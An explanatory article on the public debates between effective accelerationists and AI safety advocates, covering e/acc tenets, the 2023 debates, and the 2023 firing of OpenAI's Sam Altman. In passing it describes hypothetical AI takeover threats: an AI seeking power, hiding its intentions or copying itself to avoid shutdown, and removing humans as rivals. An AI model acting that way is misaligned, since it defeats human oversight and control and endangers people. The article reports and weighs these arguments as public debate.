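# Public debates between effective accelerationists and AI safety advocates

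## Who are the two sides, and how did they come to argue in public?

Effective accelerationism, usually written e/acc, is an online movement whose members want technology, especially artificial intelligence, to advance as fast as possible. A handful of pseudonymous Twitter users started it in 2022. Its main opponents are AI safety advocates, who argue publicly that advanced AI poses a catastrophic risk, up to human extinction, and that its development needs limits or precautions. Since March 2023 the two sides have argued on podcasts, in moderated debates, in posts on X (formerly Twitter) and in X Spaces, the platform's live group audio conversations.

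### How e/acc started

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) grew out of late-night conversations, according to its founders. In diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), a rough transcript of a Space with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the co-founder who posts as Bayeslord recalls rooms of five to twenty people at three or four in the morning. The regulars disliked AI safety campaigners and effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good with evidence and reason, and that has funded much work on AI risk. The name "effective accelerationism" copies the form of "effective altruism", and Guillaume Verdon, a physicist and e/acc co-founder who posted as Beff Jezos, said on the same Space that the group wanted to troll EA a bit. Accelerationism predates e/acc. The British philosopher Nick Land had argued for years that capitalism and technology, left to speed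 up, would remake society. The e/acc founders kept the enthusiasm but were much more confident that people would like the result.

Bayeslord also gave a more serious motive. In 2019 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a paper on the "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that some future invention might let a small group destroy civilisation. Bayeslord read it as a plea for world government and total surveillance, and worried that people with EA money and political ambitions might bring about something similar. That reading is harsher than the paper, in which Bostrom considers what stability would require if the hypothesis were true. But e/acc supporters still fear a safety bureaucracy that no one could shut down.

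Verdon announced the movement on Twitter in May 2022. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* recounts that the replies mixed approval, criticism and confusion, with several people asking what e/acc was.

### What e/acc holds

The founders' fullest early answer is *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), which Verdon and Bayeslord, writing as Jezos and bayeslord, published on 10 July of that year. They start from physics. Matter with a steady supply of energy tends, on a theory of the physicist Jeremy England, to settle into arrangements that absorb and use up more of that energy. Verdon and Bayeslord treat life as one result of this tendency and intelligence as a faster version of it. Firms and states are then larger organisms of the same kind, and capitalism is itself a form of intelligence, since it moves resources towards whichever organisation finds a use for them. Five claims follow,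 or at least the founders think they do:

- Technological progress is good in itself, and slowing it down has victims. Andreessen's version needs no physics: the trouble since the 1970s has been stagnation, and without growth politics turns into a fight over a fixed pie.
- Markets and competition find good uses for a new technology better than any central authority can.
- Technology should be open. On the Space with Andreessen, another speaker was delighted that a model's weights had leaked and wanted more of the same.
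- AI regulation deserves distrust, because regulators cannot model anything as complicated as an economy, and because big companies will bend the rules against small ones.
- A civilisation's growth shows in how much energy it captures and uses.

Two of these claims have some mathematics behind them. For the one about markets, Verdon and Bayeslord cite the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that the average fitness of a population rises at a rate set by the variance in fitness. Suppose firms growing at 2% a year make up half of an economy and firms growing at 6% make up the other half. Average growth is 4%, but the faster firms gain share, so a year later it is about 4.04%. If every firm grows at 4%, the average stays at 4%. Rules that make all firms alike therefore stop the economy from adapting. The arithmetic is right, though "fitness" here means only the ability to grow or to make copies.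 Safety advocates disagree with accelerationists on a separate question, whether the fittest AI systems would also be good for people.

The energy claim is based on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much power they use. Verdon calls moving up this scale the aim of e/acc. In Carl Sagan's version, the rating is K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10, with P in watts. Humanity uses roughly 2 × 10¹³ watts, which gives a rating of about 0.73. Reaching 1 would take some 500 times as much power, and each whole step after that would take ten billion times as much as the one before.

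The most contentious e/acc tenet is that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence and life, as its founders write in the *Notes*. Critics read this as indifference to human survival. Verdon's defenders reply that wanting minds to spread beyond biology is different from wanting people dead. Many people who display the e/acc label have never endorsed this tenet.

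### What AI safety advocates hold

The safety case also comes down to about five claims, and most of the field's jargon belongs to one or another of them.

The safety advocates' argument begins with superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. They think it is possible and that companies are on course to build it. Many add that it could arrive abruptly through recursive self-improvement, in which an AI good enough to do AI research builds a better AI, which does the research better still, and so on. A very fast version of this process is nicknamed "foom." The process runs away only if each improvement speeds up research more than the growing difficulty of the remaining problems slows it down. Otherwise, progress continues at a pace people can follow.

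Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. Safety advocates hold that nobody knows how to do this reliably for a system smarter than its makers. Some think the machine-learning methods behind ChatGPT have made it harder, as Kaste (2025) reported for the American broadcaster NPR. Engineers adjust billions of numbers in a modern model until it behaves well in training, rather than writing down its goals. The model could behave well there for reasons other than having the intended goals.

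Safety advocates cite the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named, against the natural reply that a truly intelligent machine would work out what is right. The thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so intelligence alone does not guarantee decency. This is a claim about what is possible and does not show that dangerous goals are likely. A person can accept it and still expect AI to turn out friendly.

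Advocates also believe that a failure could be permanent. People usually make technology safe by fixing it after it goes wrong, but a superintelligence that had taken control would prevent that. Someone's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe is called their p(doom). These estimates are hard to compare because one person may mean extinction this century and another may mean any permanent loss of human control.

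The last claim is that development needs limits, and there is less agreement on this one. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) covered campaigners ranging from those who want all work on superintelligence to stop immediately to those who mainly want the public to see that time may be running out. Safety advocates are particularly worried about open weights, the release of a trained model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that anyone can run or alter it. Accelerationists see such releases as protection against monopoly, but safety advocates object that nobody can recall a released model and any user can remove its safeguards.

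### From late-night Spaces to staged debates

For most of 2022, e/acc was a joke among a few accounts, though it contained some earnest ideas. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and interest in AI risk grew along with interest in AI. Early in 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who had spent two decades arguing that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity, went on the podcast *Bankless* and frightened many listeners. The accelerationists noticed, and in diyhpl.us' *grimes v. e/acc* (2023), the transcript of a Space with the musician Grimes, Verdon describes e/acc as the underdog and says that fear of AI would go unopposed without a counter-movement. Verdon also thought the debate was too subtle for tweets and better suited to long audio.

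In March 2023 the founders began to talk at length with people who disagreed with them. One result was Moment of Zen's *Effective Accelerationism and the AI Safety Debate* (2023), a podcast episode with Nathan Labenz, an AI entrepreneur and podcaster who likes the technology and takes its risks seriously. By the end of that month the dispute had spread well beyond Twitter. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) reported on an open letter, signed by Elon Musk among others, that called for a six-month halt to training models more powerful than GPT-4. The leaders of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft did not sign it. Semafor also reported on an article in *TIME* in which Yudkowsky wrote that governments might have to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

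That August George Hotz, a programmer famous for unlocking the iPhone as a teenager, debated Yudkowsky live on Twitter and YouTube. The recording, Dwarkesh Podcast's *What Are the Risks of AI Superintelligence According to Hotz and Yudkowsky* (2023), drew about 200,000 views on YouTube. In December *Forbes* matched recordings of the two voices and revealed that Beff Jezos was Verdon. Many people on both sides thought this was wrong. Verdon immediately confirmed his identity, began promoting Extropic, the AI chip company he had co-founded, and from then on debated under his own name. In Machine Learning Street Talk's *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer*, he debated Connor Leahy, chief executive of the AI safety company Conjecture. The same podcast later released *Connor Leahy*, a set of bonus interviews from the day of the debate.

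The main encounters, including two friendly ones in which e/acc's leaders set out their views at length, are these:

| Date | Speakers | Format, host and length |
|---|---|---|
| About 3 March 2023 | Verdon, Bayeslord, Andreessen | X Space, friendly conversation |
| 11 March 2023 | Verdon, Bayeslord, Labenz | Podcast debate on Moment of Zen; hosts Erik Torenberg and Dan Romero; more than 2 hours 9 minutes |
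| About 12 March 2023 | Verdon, Bayeslord, Grimes | X Space; hosts Verdon and Bayeslord |
| 15 August 2023 | Hotz, Yudkowsky | Live debate on Twitter and YouTube; moderator Dwarkesh Patel; about 90 minutes |
| 29 December 2023 | Verdon | Interview on the *Lex Fridman Podcast* |
| 2024 | Verdon, Leahy | Podcast debate on Machine Learning Street Talk; host Tim Scarfe; more than 2 hours 41 minutes |
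| 2026 | Verdon, Vitalik Buterin | Debate on e/acc and d/acc |

Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, belongs to neither side. He proposes speeding up technologies that protect people and spread power, and being more careful with the rest, an approach he calls d/acc. Liron Shapira, a safety advocate who hosts the show *Doom Debates*, has argued with accelerationists more persistently than almost anyone.

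### Who wears the label

Verdon and Bayeslord are e/acc by definition. On the March 2023 Space, Andreessen called himself an "un-ironic accelerationist" but was not sure he was a full effective one. Verdon heard him out and assured him that he was. Andreessen later added "e/acc" to his profile, as did Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator. In October 2023 Andreessen published the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which many readers take to be the movement's creed. Hotz argued against Yudkowsky as a sceptic about sudden takeoff and did not speak for e/acc.

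By 2026 the e/acc label mattered less. eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a guide to the camps from the news agency AFP, includes neither e/acc nor Verdon. It lists as accelerationists Andreessen, Tan, former White House adviser David Sacks, Jensen Huang, who heads the chip maker Nvidia, and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who has long dismissed existential danger as overblown. Several of these people have money or political access that the founders of e/acc lacked in 2022. Andreessen and his allies now fund political action committees that back pro-AI lawmakers in both American parties, and the AI company Anthropic is leading an effort to match them.

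The other camp has changed too. AFP's list of "doomers" still includes Yudkowsky, but it also includes the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Dario Amodei, whose company, Anthropic, builds some of the most powerful AI. Accelerationists call that hypocrisy, or a scheme to crush smaller rivals with regulation. AFP places large firms, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, in a cautious middle group that talks about safety while working to keep regulation light.

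Safety advocates now also seek an audience outside debates. The videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British campaign group, got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. One video that the group paid an established YouTuber to make got 1.6 million.

### Who is missing from the stage

Nobody in the table was there to speak for the many people whose main concern is the harm AI already does, so the debates alone give a skewed picture of the field. Grimes said early on that she would rather not talk about AI ethics because she did not know enough about it. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* counts people alarmed by today's chatbots and deepfakes as a separate faction from those who fear the far future. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*,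 object even to that division. They describe the usual caricature of an "Ethics" camp and an "Alignment" camp that despise each other, then discuss what the two have in common.

The people who do technical safety work inside AI companies are also mostly absent, and they do not all think like Yudkowsky or Leahy. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) used interviews with 17 experts to find out which views in the field are consensus, contested or fringe. Interviews were needed because many opinions are unpublished and shared only in lunchtime conversations at the labs, if at all.

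This affects how much winning a debate proves. Yudkowsky thinks catastrophe is close to certain on the present course, so an opponent can beat him by showing that it is possible but far from certain. That would not refute someone whose p(doom) is 5%, who might still want most of the same precautions.

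## What did the two sides argue about in the first debates of 2023?

In March 2023, in two exchanges about a day apart, the founders of e/acc spent much of their time arguing about the word "safety". They had nothing against making AI work well, but they objected to the word and to what they thought other people wanted to do with it. By September, accelerationists were making mathematical arguments about eigenvalues.

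### "The wrong frame"

The first debate was a podcast with Nathan Labenz. Most of the first 48 minutes covered e/acc itself, including transhumanism, and the discussion then moved to why AI safety is "the wrong frame". Pushback against e/acc began at 56 minutes, and an 18-minute section on the case for AI safety began at 1 hour 6 minutes. These timings come from the chapter list Moment of Zen published, which gives topics but not arguments, so it doesn't show how well Labenz made the case.

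The founders' complaint is better documented, because Bayeslord repeated it on the Space with Grimes that diyhpl.us transcribed. Bayeslord had no problem with alignment research, since people want models that are predictable and follow instructions, and making them so is part of building any tool. Bayeslord objected to people who want power or regulation using the vocabulary of alignment to get it. The examples were a licence to use an A100, an Nvidia chip for AI work, and, at the extreme, sabotage of the Taiwanese factories that make advanced chips. Verdon suggested that "reliability" might be a more accurate name than "alignment".

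The founders concede a lot here, because alignment researchers also want AI to be predictable and obedient. But they deny that AI needs anything beyond normal engineering, and using different terms doesn't settle that disagreement. Safety advocates doubt that people would survive the worst faults long enough to fix them.

Verdon also disliked a popular meme that shows a language model as a tentacled monster with a friendly face stuck on the front. He said that GPT learned from human writing, so anyone who calls it a monster is calling people monsters. But human writing contains plenty of cruelty and deceit as well as kindness, so knowing that a model learned from it does not show which of these the model will imitate.

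One of the podcast's later chapters is about whether humans are now in the position Neanderthals were in before modern humans arrived. Safety advocates like this comparison because it illustrates how a species can lose out to cleverer relatives who never planned to destroy it. Its weakness is that nobody could design or test modern humans in advance, as developers can with AI.

The founders' best argument is in the last chapter title, "Doomerism has an unpriced opportunity cost of upside." They mean that safety advocates don't count the people who would die because of delay, and it is fair to ask for that count. Suppose that a year's delay leads to 10 million deaths that AI-designed medicine would have prevented. There are about 8 billion people, so, counting only those now alive, the delay is worth it if it cuts the chance of extinction by more than 10 million ÷ 8 billion, or 0.125 percentage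 points. Counting those deaths therefore doesn't settle the argument in favor of acceleration, because the answer still depends on how much a year's delay would reduce the risk. Anyone who thinks it wouldn't reduce the risk at all should still reject the delay.

### Grimes asks for less dunking

Grimes called herself anti-doomer and told her hosts that there was not much tension between them. She complained that memes left no position between "doomers" and "accelerationists". At parties she kept meeting people who apologised at length before saying that researchers should understand how AI systems work. People alarmed by a tweet that offered a choice between acceleration and Skynet had forwarded it to her.

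Grimes argued that all this would backfire. She said e/acc posts had recently forced her to beg a powerful lobbyist not to pursue top-down regulation. She also argued that mocking Yudkowsky leads newcomers to look him up, and that they will find far more written about doom than about optimism. Her evidence was a handful of anecdotes, but she was judging e/acc by its own aims, so her hosts could hardly dismiss her argument as doomer talk.

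Verdon answered that fear is also harmful. He said some people in EA circles become depressed or suicidal, and that ridicule can calm people down. He spoke from some experience. On the earlier Space with Andreessen, according to diyhpl.us, he recalled that understanding the forces behind life and intelligence had pulled him out of nihilism. He wanted engineers to think of themselves as heroes, and he saw no reason for the weaker side in the argument to hold back. He also brought up the physicists who worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere and did the maths to find out. The example is awkward for him because those physicists had equations that covered the case and did the calculation before the test, while safety advocates complain that nobody can yet do the same for AI.

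The only concrete disagreement was about open weights. A speaker named Amjad said that OpenAI had held back GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of misuse, but the feared harm never came. He added that a model the size of GPT-3 could now run on a laptop, and nothing had changed. Grimes replied that a year had passed between her address leaking and someone coming to her house to kill her, so a few days without harm prove little. It was the best reply of the conversation, but nobody pursued it. Bayeslord agreed that the timing of releases was a subtle issue and returned the discussion to messaging.

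Bayeslord and Grimes had found a real disagreement about open weights but dropped it. Later Bayeslord was still struggling to find the real points of tension, and Grimes said there weren't any, only bad communication. She was right about alignment research and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, which Bayeslord praised warmly.

### Who should hold the power?

In August, George Hotz, who accepted much of the safety advocates' case, debated Connor Leahy for 90 minutes on Machine Learning Street Talk, with no audience questions. Hotz said he was not e/acc, but he thought only two positions were defensible: something like e/acc, or blowing up technology and living in the woods.

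Hotz began by agreeing that machines will surpass human intelligence and that intelligence is very dangerous. He feared that a small group would have a superintelligence when he had none, and compared this to one man ruling a whole farm of chickens because he is smarter than they are. He wanted AI to be open source, so that everyone could run a powerful model on their own computer to protect them from manipulation, spam and the state. He saw alignment as a political problem because he believed his own computer would serve his interests and Google would not.

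Leahy agreed that a superintelligence in the hands of a sadist could be worse than extinction, but he doubted that humanity would get that far. He argued that unless someone solved some very hard technical problems, nobody would have a superintelligence on their side. The superintelligences would deal with each other, and people would lose their role, as horses did in transport.

They then argued at length about whether people can coordinate without tyranny. Leahy called coordination a technology that people can improve, and cited a video of a furious row in a parliament where nobody threw a punch. Hotz attributed the restraint to fear. He said he would have a chance against another chimp but none against the FBI. Leahy asked why, then, he did not live in Somalia. Hotz compared himself to a zoo tiger too weak to give up the free food. He added that America was a better place to build an AI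 that could build him a spaceship, in which he would leave everyone behind at close to the speed of light. His honest answer weakened his case, because if even Hotz picks order over sovereignty when he has the choice, most people will.

The most useful exchange was about limits on computing power. Leahy had proposed a temporary cap on the number of operations anyone may use to train a model, to give researchers a few years to catch up. Hotz thought the cap was far too low and proposed instead that no organisation should control more than a fixed share of the world's computing power, perhaps 20%. He took the idea from cryptocurrencies, where anyone with 51% of a network's computing power can rewrite recent payments.

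Hotz's cap on shares of computing power stops anyone from getting far ahead of everyone else, while Leahy's cap on operations is meant to keep everyone below a dangerous level. If the world's computing power grew tenfold, Hotz's rule would let the largest training run grow tenfold too. Leahy's limit would stay the same, though many more people could afford to reach it. Leahy objected that more than a hundred actors already had enough hardware to "break the world" if they found the right software. If so, keeping their shares equal doesn't help much.

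Hotz argued against any kind of pause by saying that people forget the baseline, the danger that exists anyway. His company makes driver-assistance devices, and he argued that a device that causes one crash is well worth having if there would have been five without it. He also thought that waiting was dangerous in a world full of nuclear weapons. Leahy agreed that the baseline was bad, but he thought AI would shorten the time left before someone sets off a doomsday device.

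The debate stalled when Leahy asked what to do with a dangerously powerful algorithm. Hotz said he would post it online at once, because otherwise the government would seize it. He accepted that some killers would get it too, just as terrorists use encrypted messaging. Leahy then asked him to imagine a device that could destroy the universe and that anyone could make with kitchen tools. Hotz said that humanity would be dead whatever it did, and that only a tyranny could prevent this, but he would rather die than live under one. Leahy thought that large numbers of people could agree not to build such a device and remain mostly free. Facts about AI could not settle the disagreement, because Hotz was stating a preference. In Leahy's scenario, a policy based on that preference would mean death for everyone else too.

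Hotz conceded one technical point to Leahy. Leahy argued that a chess program tries to get queens, although nobody told it to, because queens help it win, and that most goals are likewise easier to reach with more power and resources. Hotz at first denied that powerful optimisers seek power by default, but later accepted that the right sort of algorithm would. He argued that it would succeed only if it had no rivals. An AI a hundred times smarter than people could take over Microsoft's cloud, he said, unless an equally capable AI was defending it. He said he would treat his own AI as a friend and hope it didn't turn on him.

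### Does speed matter?

That left Hotz relying on rival AIs to hold each other back. In the Dwarkesh Podcast debate, the two men first discussed the question of speed, and then Yudkowsky attacked this hope.

Hotz accepted the orthogonality thesis and agreed that AI can improve itself. But he rejected the idea that a program in a server farm would suddenly become so capable that it kills everyone with microscopic diamond robots. He said this was an extraordinary claim that needed extraordinary evidence. Yudkowsky replied that a big enough gap between AI and people would lead to disaster however long it took to open. He compared people to planets, helpful AIs to moons and hostile ones to suns, and said that no number of planets and moons outweighs a sun. When Hotz called companies and governments superintelligences that people already live with, Yudkowsky answered that people can often spot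 a company's mistakes, but that no group of humans, with any amount of practice, could beat the chess program Stockfish 15.

Hotz kept saying that the two had agreed there would be no foom, and Yudkowsky kept replying that he had not agreed to this and that his case did not depend on it. Hotz had a good practical reason to press the point, since politicians will want to know whether superintelligence is one, ten or a thousand years away, and slow progress leaves time to solve alignment. Yudkowsky laughed at the last part because he had seen the people working on alignment and did not expect them to solve it. *Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a viewer's critique, agrees with Hotz that timing matters, but faults him for arguing that because nobody knows when superintelligence will arrive, it must be decades away.

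Hotz also argued that AIs seeking resources would go after easier targets, such as Jupiter, before a planet full of people who fight back. Patel asked what would happen when they had finished, and Hotz left that to future generations. Yudkowsky said that exponential growth does not work like that. *George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky AI Safety Debate*, a viewer's summary on the forum LessWrong, gives figures that show why. Humanity uses about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kg of material. The Moon, Mars, Mercury, the moons of Jupiter and the asteroid belt contain about 1.44 × 10²⁴ kg, or 1.3 billion times as much, which is only about 30 doublings. That would take about 700 years if use doubled every 23 years or so, as the present economy does, and about 150 years if it doubled every five. (The summary gives 649 years for the five-year case, which looks like a mistake.) The day after the debate, Hotz wrote on his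 blog, geohot, that an economy doubling every two years sounded awesome. If its use of material kept pace, it would use up all that material in about 60 years.

Yudkowsky thought humans would not last even that long. He argued that removing them would be a sensible first move for a superintelligence, because they could build others to rival it.

### Could superintelligences trust each other?

Hotz mainly argued that the AIs would be too busy betraying one another to unite against people. Near the end of the debate, the two men traced this to the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a standard game theory puzzle in which two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. The numbers below are commonly used payoffs, with player A's first.

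| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. So A does better by defecting whatever B does, and the same goes for B. Both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. People often escape this trap because they expect to meet again or because a court will enforce their contract, but neither applies in a game played only once.

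There is a way out if the players are computer programs that can read each other's code. The simplest program cooperates only with exact copies of itself. This works, but two copies will stop cooperating if they differ by even a comma. A cleverer program cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that the other will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

Two such programs cooperate because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem, even though each seems to be waiting for the other. Let P be the statement "both programs cooperate". If P had a proof, each program would find in it a proof that the other cooperates, so both would cooperate and P would be true. The programs' formal system can therefore prove "if P has a proof, then P". By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove a statement of that form can also prove P itself. So the proof exists, both programs find it, and each gets 3. Against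 a program that always defects, they find no proof and defect as well, so the defector gains nothing by cheating.

Hotz knew this work, and notes on geohot that MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, had shown it for "modal agents", idealised programs that decide by what they can prove about each other. He was 99% sure that complex systems in the real world, with limited time, could not do it, mainly because advanced AIs will be huge tables of numbers that nobody can reason about formally. He added that a proof about all programs in general is impossible, and that handing over his source code is the last thing he would do in a negotiation anyway. According to the LessWrong summary, he also raised the problem that each AI has an incentive to send false information. Even if B sends A some code, A cannot tell whether B is running it.

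None of these objections is decisive. A programmer who wants to be trusted can write a program that is easy to check, so nobody needs a method that can predict what every program will do. On the same LessWrong page, one commenter suggests that each AI could keep its own workings private and send a small, readable program to bargain for it. Another asks what would stop an AI from sending a program that bargains in good faith and breaking the deal afterwards.

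A third commenter tries to fix this with hardware. One AI writes a program that takes 10 seconds to unpack on a known chip, and the other runs it and sends back a secret that the program generates. If the reply arrives after 10.5 seconds, and the fastest known simulator would need 20, then the program probably ran unmodified on the real chip. The scheme fails if the other side has secretly built a faster simulator or tampered with its chips. Still, people came up with it in a comment thread. The other viewer sensibly argues that humans are in no position to say which problems a superintelligence cannot solve, and 99% looks too high.

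The bigger weakness in Hotz's argument is that humans could be in danger even if AIs could not trust each other. He himself described AIs with different goals teaming up to defeat another and share out what it owned. They would need only enough trust to get through one fight, and an alliance against humans would not need to last any longer. AIs that could not trust each other would not be any kinder to people, either. Hotz ended by picturing superintelligences in endless conflict, and said he was fine with that.

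Yudkowsky closed by arguing that if no superintelligence wants people to live happily, no clever way of playing them off against each other will make it happen. He compared such hopes to a perpetual motion machine, whose inventor keeps adding gears until the flaw is too hard to see. This argument is too quick, because people can be served well by others who don't care about them. Bakers feed strangers without loving them, and accelerationists admire markets for that reason. But bakers need customers, and Hotz never explained what a superintelligence would need from people. Yudkowsky also assumed that nobody can align such systems, which one LessWrong commenter said is far from obvious to the people working on it.

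### Four hours with the e/acc regulars

In September, Liron Shapira debated effective accelerationists in an X Space that ran for nearly four hours. He released the recording on 30 December 2025 with a new introduction and a list of chapters. The chapter titles are Shapira's own and seldom record who argued what, so they are better evidence of the topics than of who won. *I Debated Beff Jezos and His "e/acc" Army* (Shapira, 2025) presents the e/acc position as follows: speeding up technology always has the highest expected value, and superintelligence is unlikely to doom humanity because that would be an exception to this rule. Shapira thinks superintelligence is the exception. He says that Verdon has refused to debate him since.

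Shapira argued with other e/acc supporters for the first hour, before Bayeslord joined at 1:03 and Verdon at 1:12. They started with foom and the feedback loop behind it, and later spent 17 minutes on mathematical objections, including some about eigenvalues. If each improvement to an AI leads to another g times as large, an initial improvement of size 1 produces a total of 1 + g + g² + …, which equals 1/(1 − g) when g is below 1. With g = 0.5 the total is 2, and with g = 0.9 it is 10. Once g reaches 1, the total grows without limit. When several things feed one another, such as software, chips and data, the largest eigenvalue of the system takes the place of g. The algebra is not in dispute, but it could not settle the argument without a measured value of g, which nobody had in 2023.

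Another mathematical objection concerned ergodicity. A process is ergodic if one player's results over a long time match the average over many players. Many gambles are not ergodic. For example, a bet that triples your money two times in three and otherwise takes all of it doubles your stake on average, but anyone who keeps betting everything eventually goes broke. This is a problem for the rule that Shapira attributes to e/acc, which is to always choose the highest expected value, because that rule is good advice only for those who can survive their losses.

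The two sides argued for 18 minutes about when a tool becomes an agent. A chatbot answers a question and stops. But a short script can give it a goal, prompt it for the next step, carry out that step, report the result and prompt it again. The model is unchanged, but the model and script together now pursue a goal. So accelerationists cannot rely on AI staying a tool unless they expect nobody to write such a script. They can fairly reply that the model's capability limits how dangerous such an agent can be.

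Accelerationists relied more heavily on physical limits. The chapters cover chaos theory and the limits of prediction, hardware as a brake on better algorithms, and the delays of acting in the real world, including companies' caps on how often a program may call their models. Hotz had similarly argued against Leahy that turning a discovery into a product takes years. These limits do slow an AI down and weaken the case for the fastest versions of foom, but humans face most of them too. They keep people safe only if they hold an AI below the level at which it could beat humans. A chapter on a 10-megabyte AI virus considers the opposite possibility, that intelligence might need very little hardware. Leahy had suggested in August that an undiscovered algorithm could reach human level on the computing power of a phone.

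The last long argument, which took about 21 minutes, was over whether people could turn an AI off. Someone who thinks of AI as a machine expects to be able to unplug it. Safety advocates reply that, as in the reasoning about queens in chess, an AI would have a reason to avoid being turned off because it cannot reach its goal while it is off. It might hide its intentions or copy itself elsewhere. Even an AI with no such motive could be hard to stop if hospitals and banks depended on it. The final chapter of the four-hour debate is called "Why Liron is 'e/acc at Heart'", since both sides favoured technology in general and disagreed about one case, AI.

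### What changed between March and September

In March accelerationists mostly criticized the effects of the safety argument. They said it depressed engineers, served to justify monopolies and obscured the harm of delaying AI. These criticisms could all be true even if AI is on course to kill everyone. By September accelerationists were giving reasons to think AI would not kill everyone, including rival AIs and limits on hardware and prediction. These later arguments are better because evidence could show that they are wrong.

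Safety advocates changed which claims they would defend. Leahy called a sudden takeoff unlikely, and Yudkowsky said his case did not require one. This made their position harder to refute, but it was also less clear what evidence would change their minds if progress turned out to be gradual. Some of the shift came from who was speaking. Grimes had gone on her Space to talk about memes, while Hotz, who made the most developed accelerationist arguments of August, was not a member of the movement. Verdon and Bayeslord may not have changed their minds about anything, since they were facing opponents who asked how, step by step, it would all turn out well.

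## Was Sam Altman's firing an "effective altruist coup"?

In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Two of the four directors responsible had close ties to effective altruism (EA), and by the following Monday people on X and in the press were calling the firing an EA coup. Bayeslord had complained that March that people who wanted power were using the vocabulary of alignment to get it, and many accelerationists thought the firing was an example. Most of the people involved have since testified under oath. Their testimony supports parts of the coup story but contains little evidence for the part accelerationists cared about, that the directors fired Altman to slow AI down.

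### Five days in November

OpenAI was unusual in that a nonprofit controlled the business that sold ChatGPT. The nonprofit's directors owed their duty to its mission rather than to investors. That mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever a human mind can do, benefits all of humanity. The board had six members in November 2023. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The other three members, from outside the company, were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

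On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors removed Altman. They said in a statement that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. Brockman quit the same day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive, but by Sunday night the board had replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI, offered Altman and Brockman a new research division.

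By Monday afternoon, more than 95% of OpenAI's staff had signed a letter threatening to quit unless Altman and Brockman came back, Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* reported. Sutskever apologised and signed it too. The two sides agreed in principle on Altman's return overnight into 22 November, according to a blog post from that day, *OpenAI* (Zvi, 2023). The new board consisted of D'Angelo, the former Salesforce executive Bret Taylor and the former US treasury secretary Larry Summers.

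The revolt is poor evidence about whether Altman had been candid. The directors had told employees almost nothing, and many employees stood to lose money because the firing derailed a planned sale of their shares that valued the company at $86 billion.

### How the coup story formed

People inside OpenAI were using the word "coup" almost immediately. At a staff meeting after the firing, employees asked Sutskever whether it was a coup. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley later testified in court that directors had heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning staff to say there had been "an evil coup". She was repeating what others had told the board, so her testimony is weak evidence of what the two men said.

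The best-known version outside the company came from Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. "If this is really some EA, decel, AI safety coup at OpenAI," he wrote, the board had just destroyed $80 billion of value and investors would sue. He did not claim to know that it was a coup. Roberts (2023), in *OpenAI's crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, quoted the post in *Fortune* on Monday 20 November. "Decel" is an accelerationist insult for anyone who wants AI slowed, so e/acc's vocabulary had already reached the head of a large company.

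Roberts was also cautious and wrote that it was hard to know how much EA had contributed. But he opened by comparing OpenAI with FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange founded by Sam Bankman-Fried, the most famous effective altruist, who was then awaiting sentencing for fraud. Readers had just spent a year learning about EA from that scandal, so a second company in chaos with people linked to EA on its board looked like part of a pattern.

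Vinod Khosla, who runs a venture capital firm that had invested in OpenAI, wrote an opinion piece for The Information that blamed the firing on the directors' "religion" of effective altruism and its misapplication. He said this could have set back free doctors for everyone and nearly free tutors for every child. He also mocked Toner's job title, saying that such titles give people a false sense that they understand how innovation works. Khosla knew OpenAI well, but he also had a lot of money in it, and he offered no evidence about what the directors had said to each other or to Altman.

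The Daily Beast's *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI's Sam Altman Firing Fiasco*, another opinion piece, contains the most complete argument. An OpenAI executive had told staff that the firing was not a response to malfeasance. If so, the writer reasoned, the complaint about candour was a pretext, and the real reason must be something the directors had in common. The writer identified this as a fear that superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity, and concluded that "a tiny group of doomsayers" had hijacked the company.

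Other commentators used a looser form of the idea. Infonomena's *Disaster Altruism and the Weekend Revolution at OpenAI* called the kind of people on the board "decels", "doomers" and "effective altruists", but acknowledged that not every director fitted. A safety motive looked more likely for a few days after Reuters reported that a research advance called Q* might have alarmed the board. Several sources then cast doubt on that, according to CJR's *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023).

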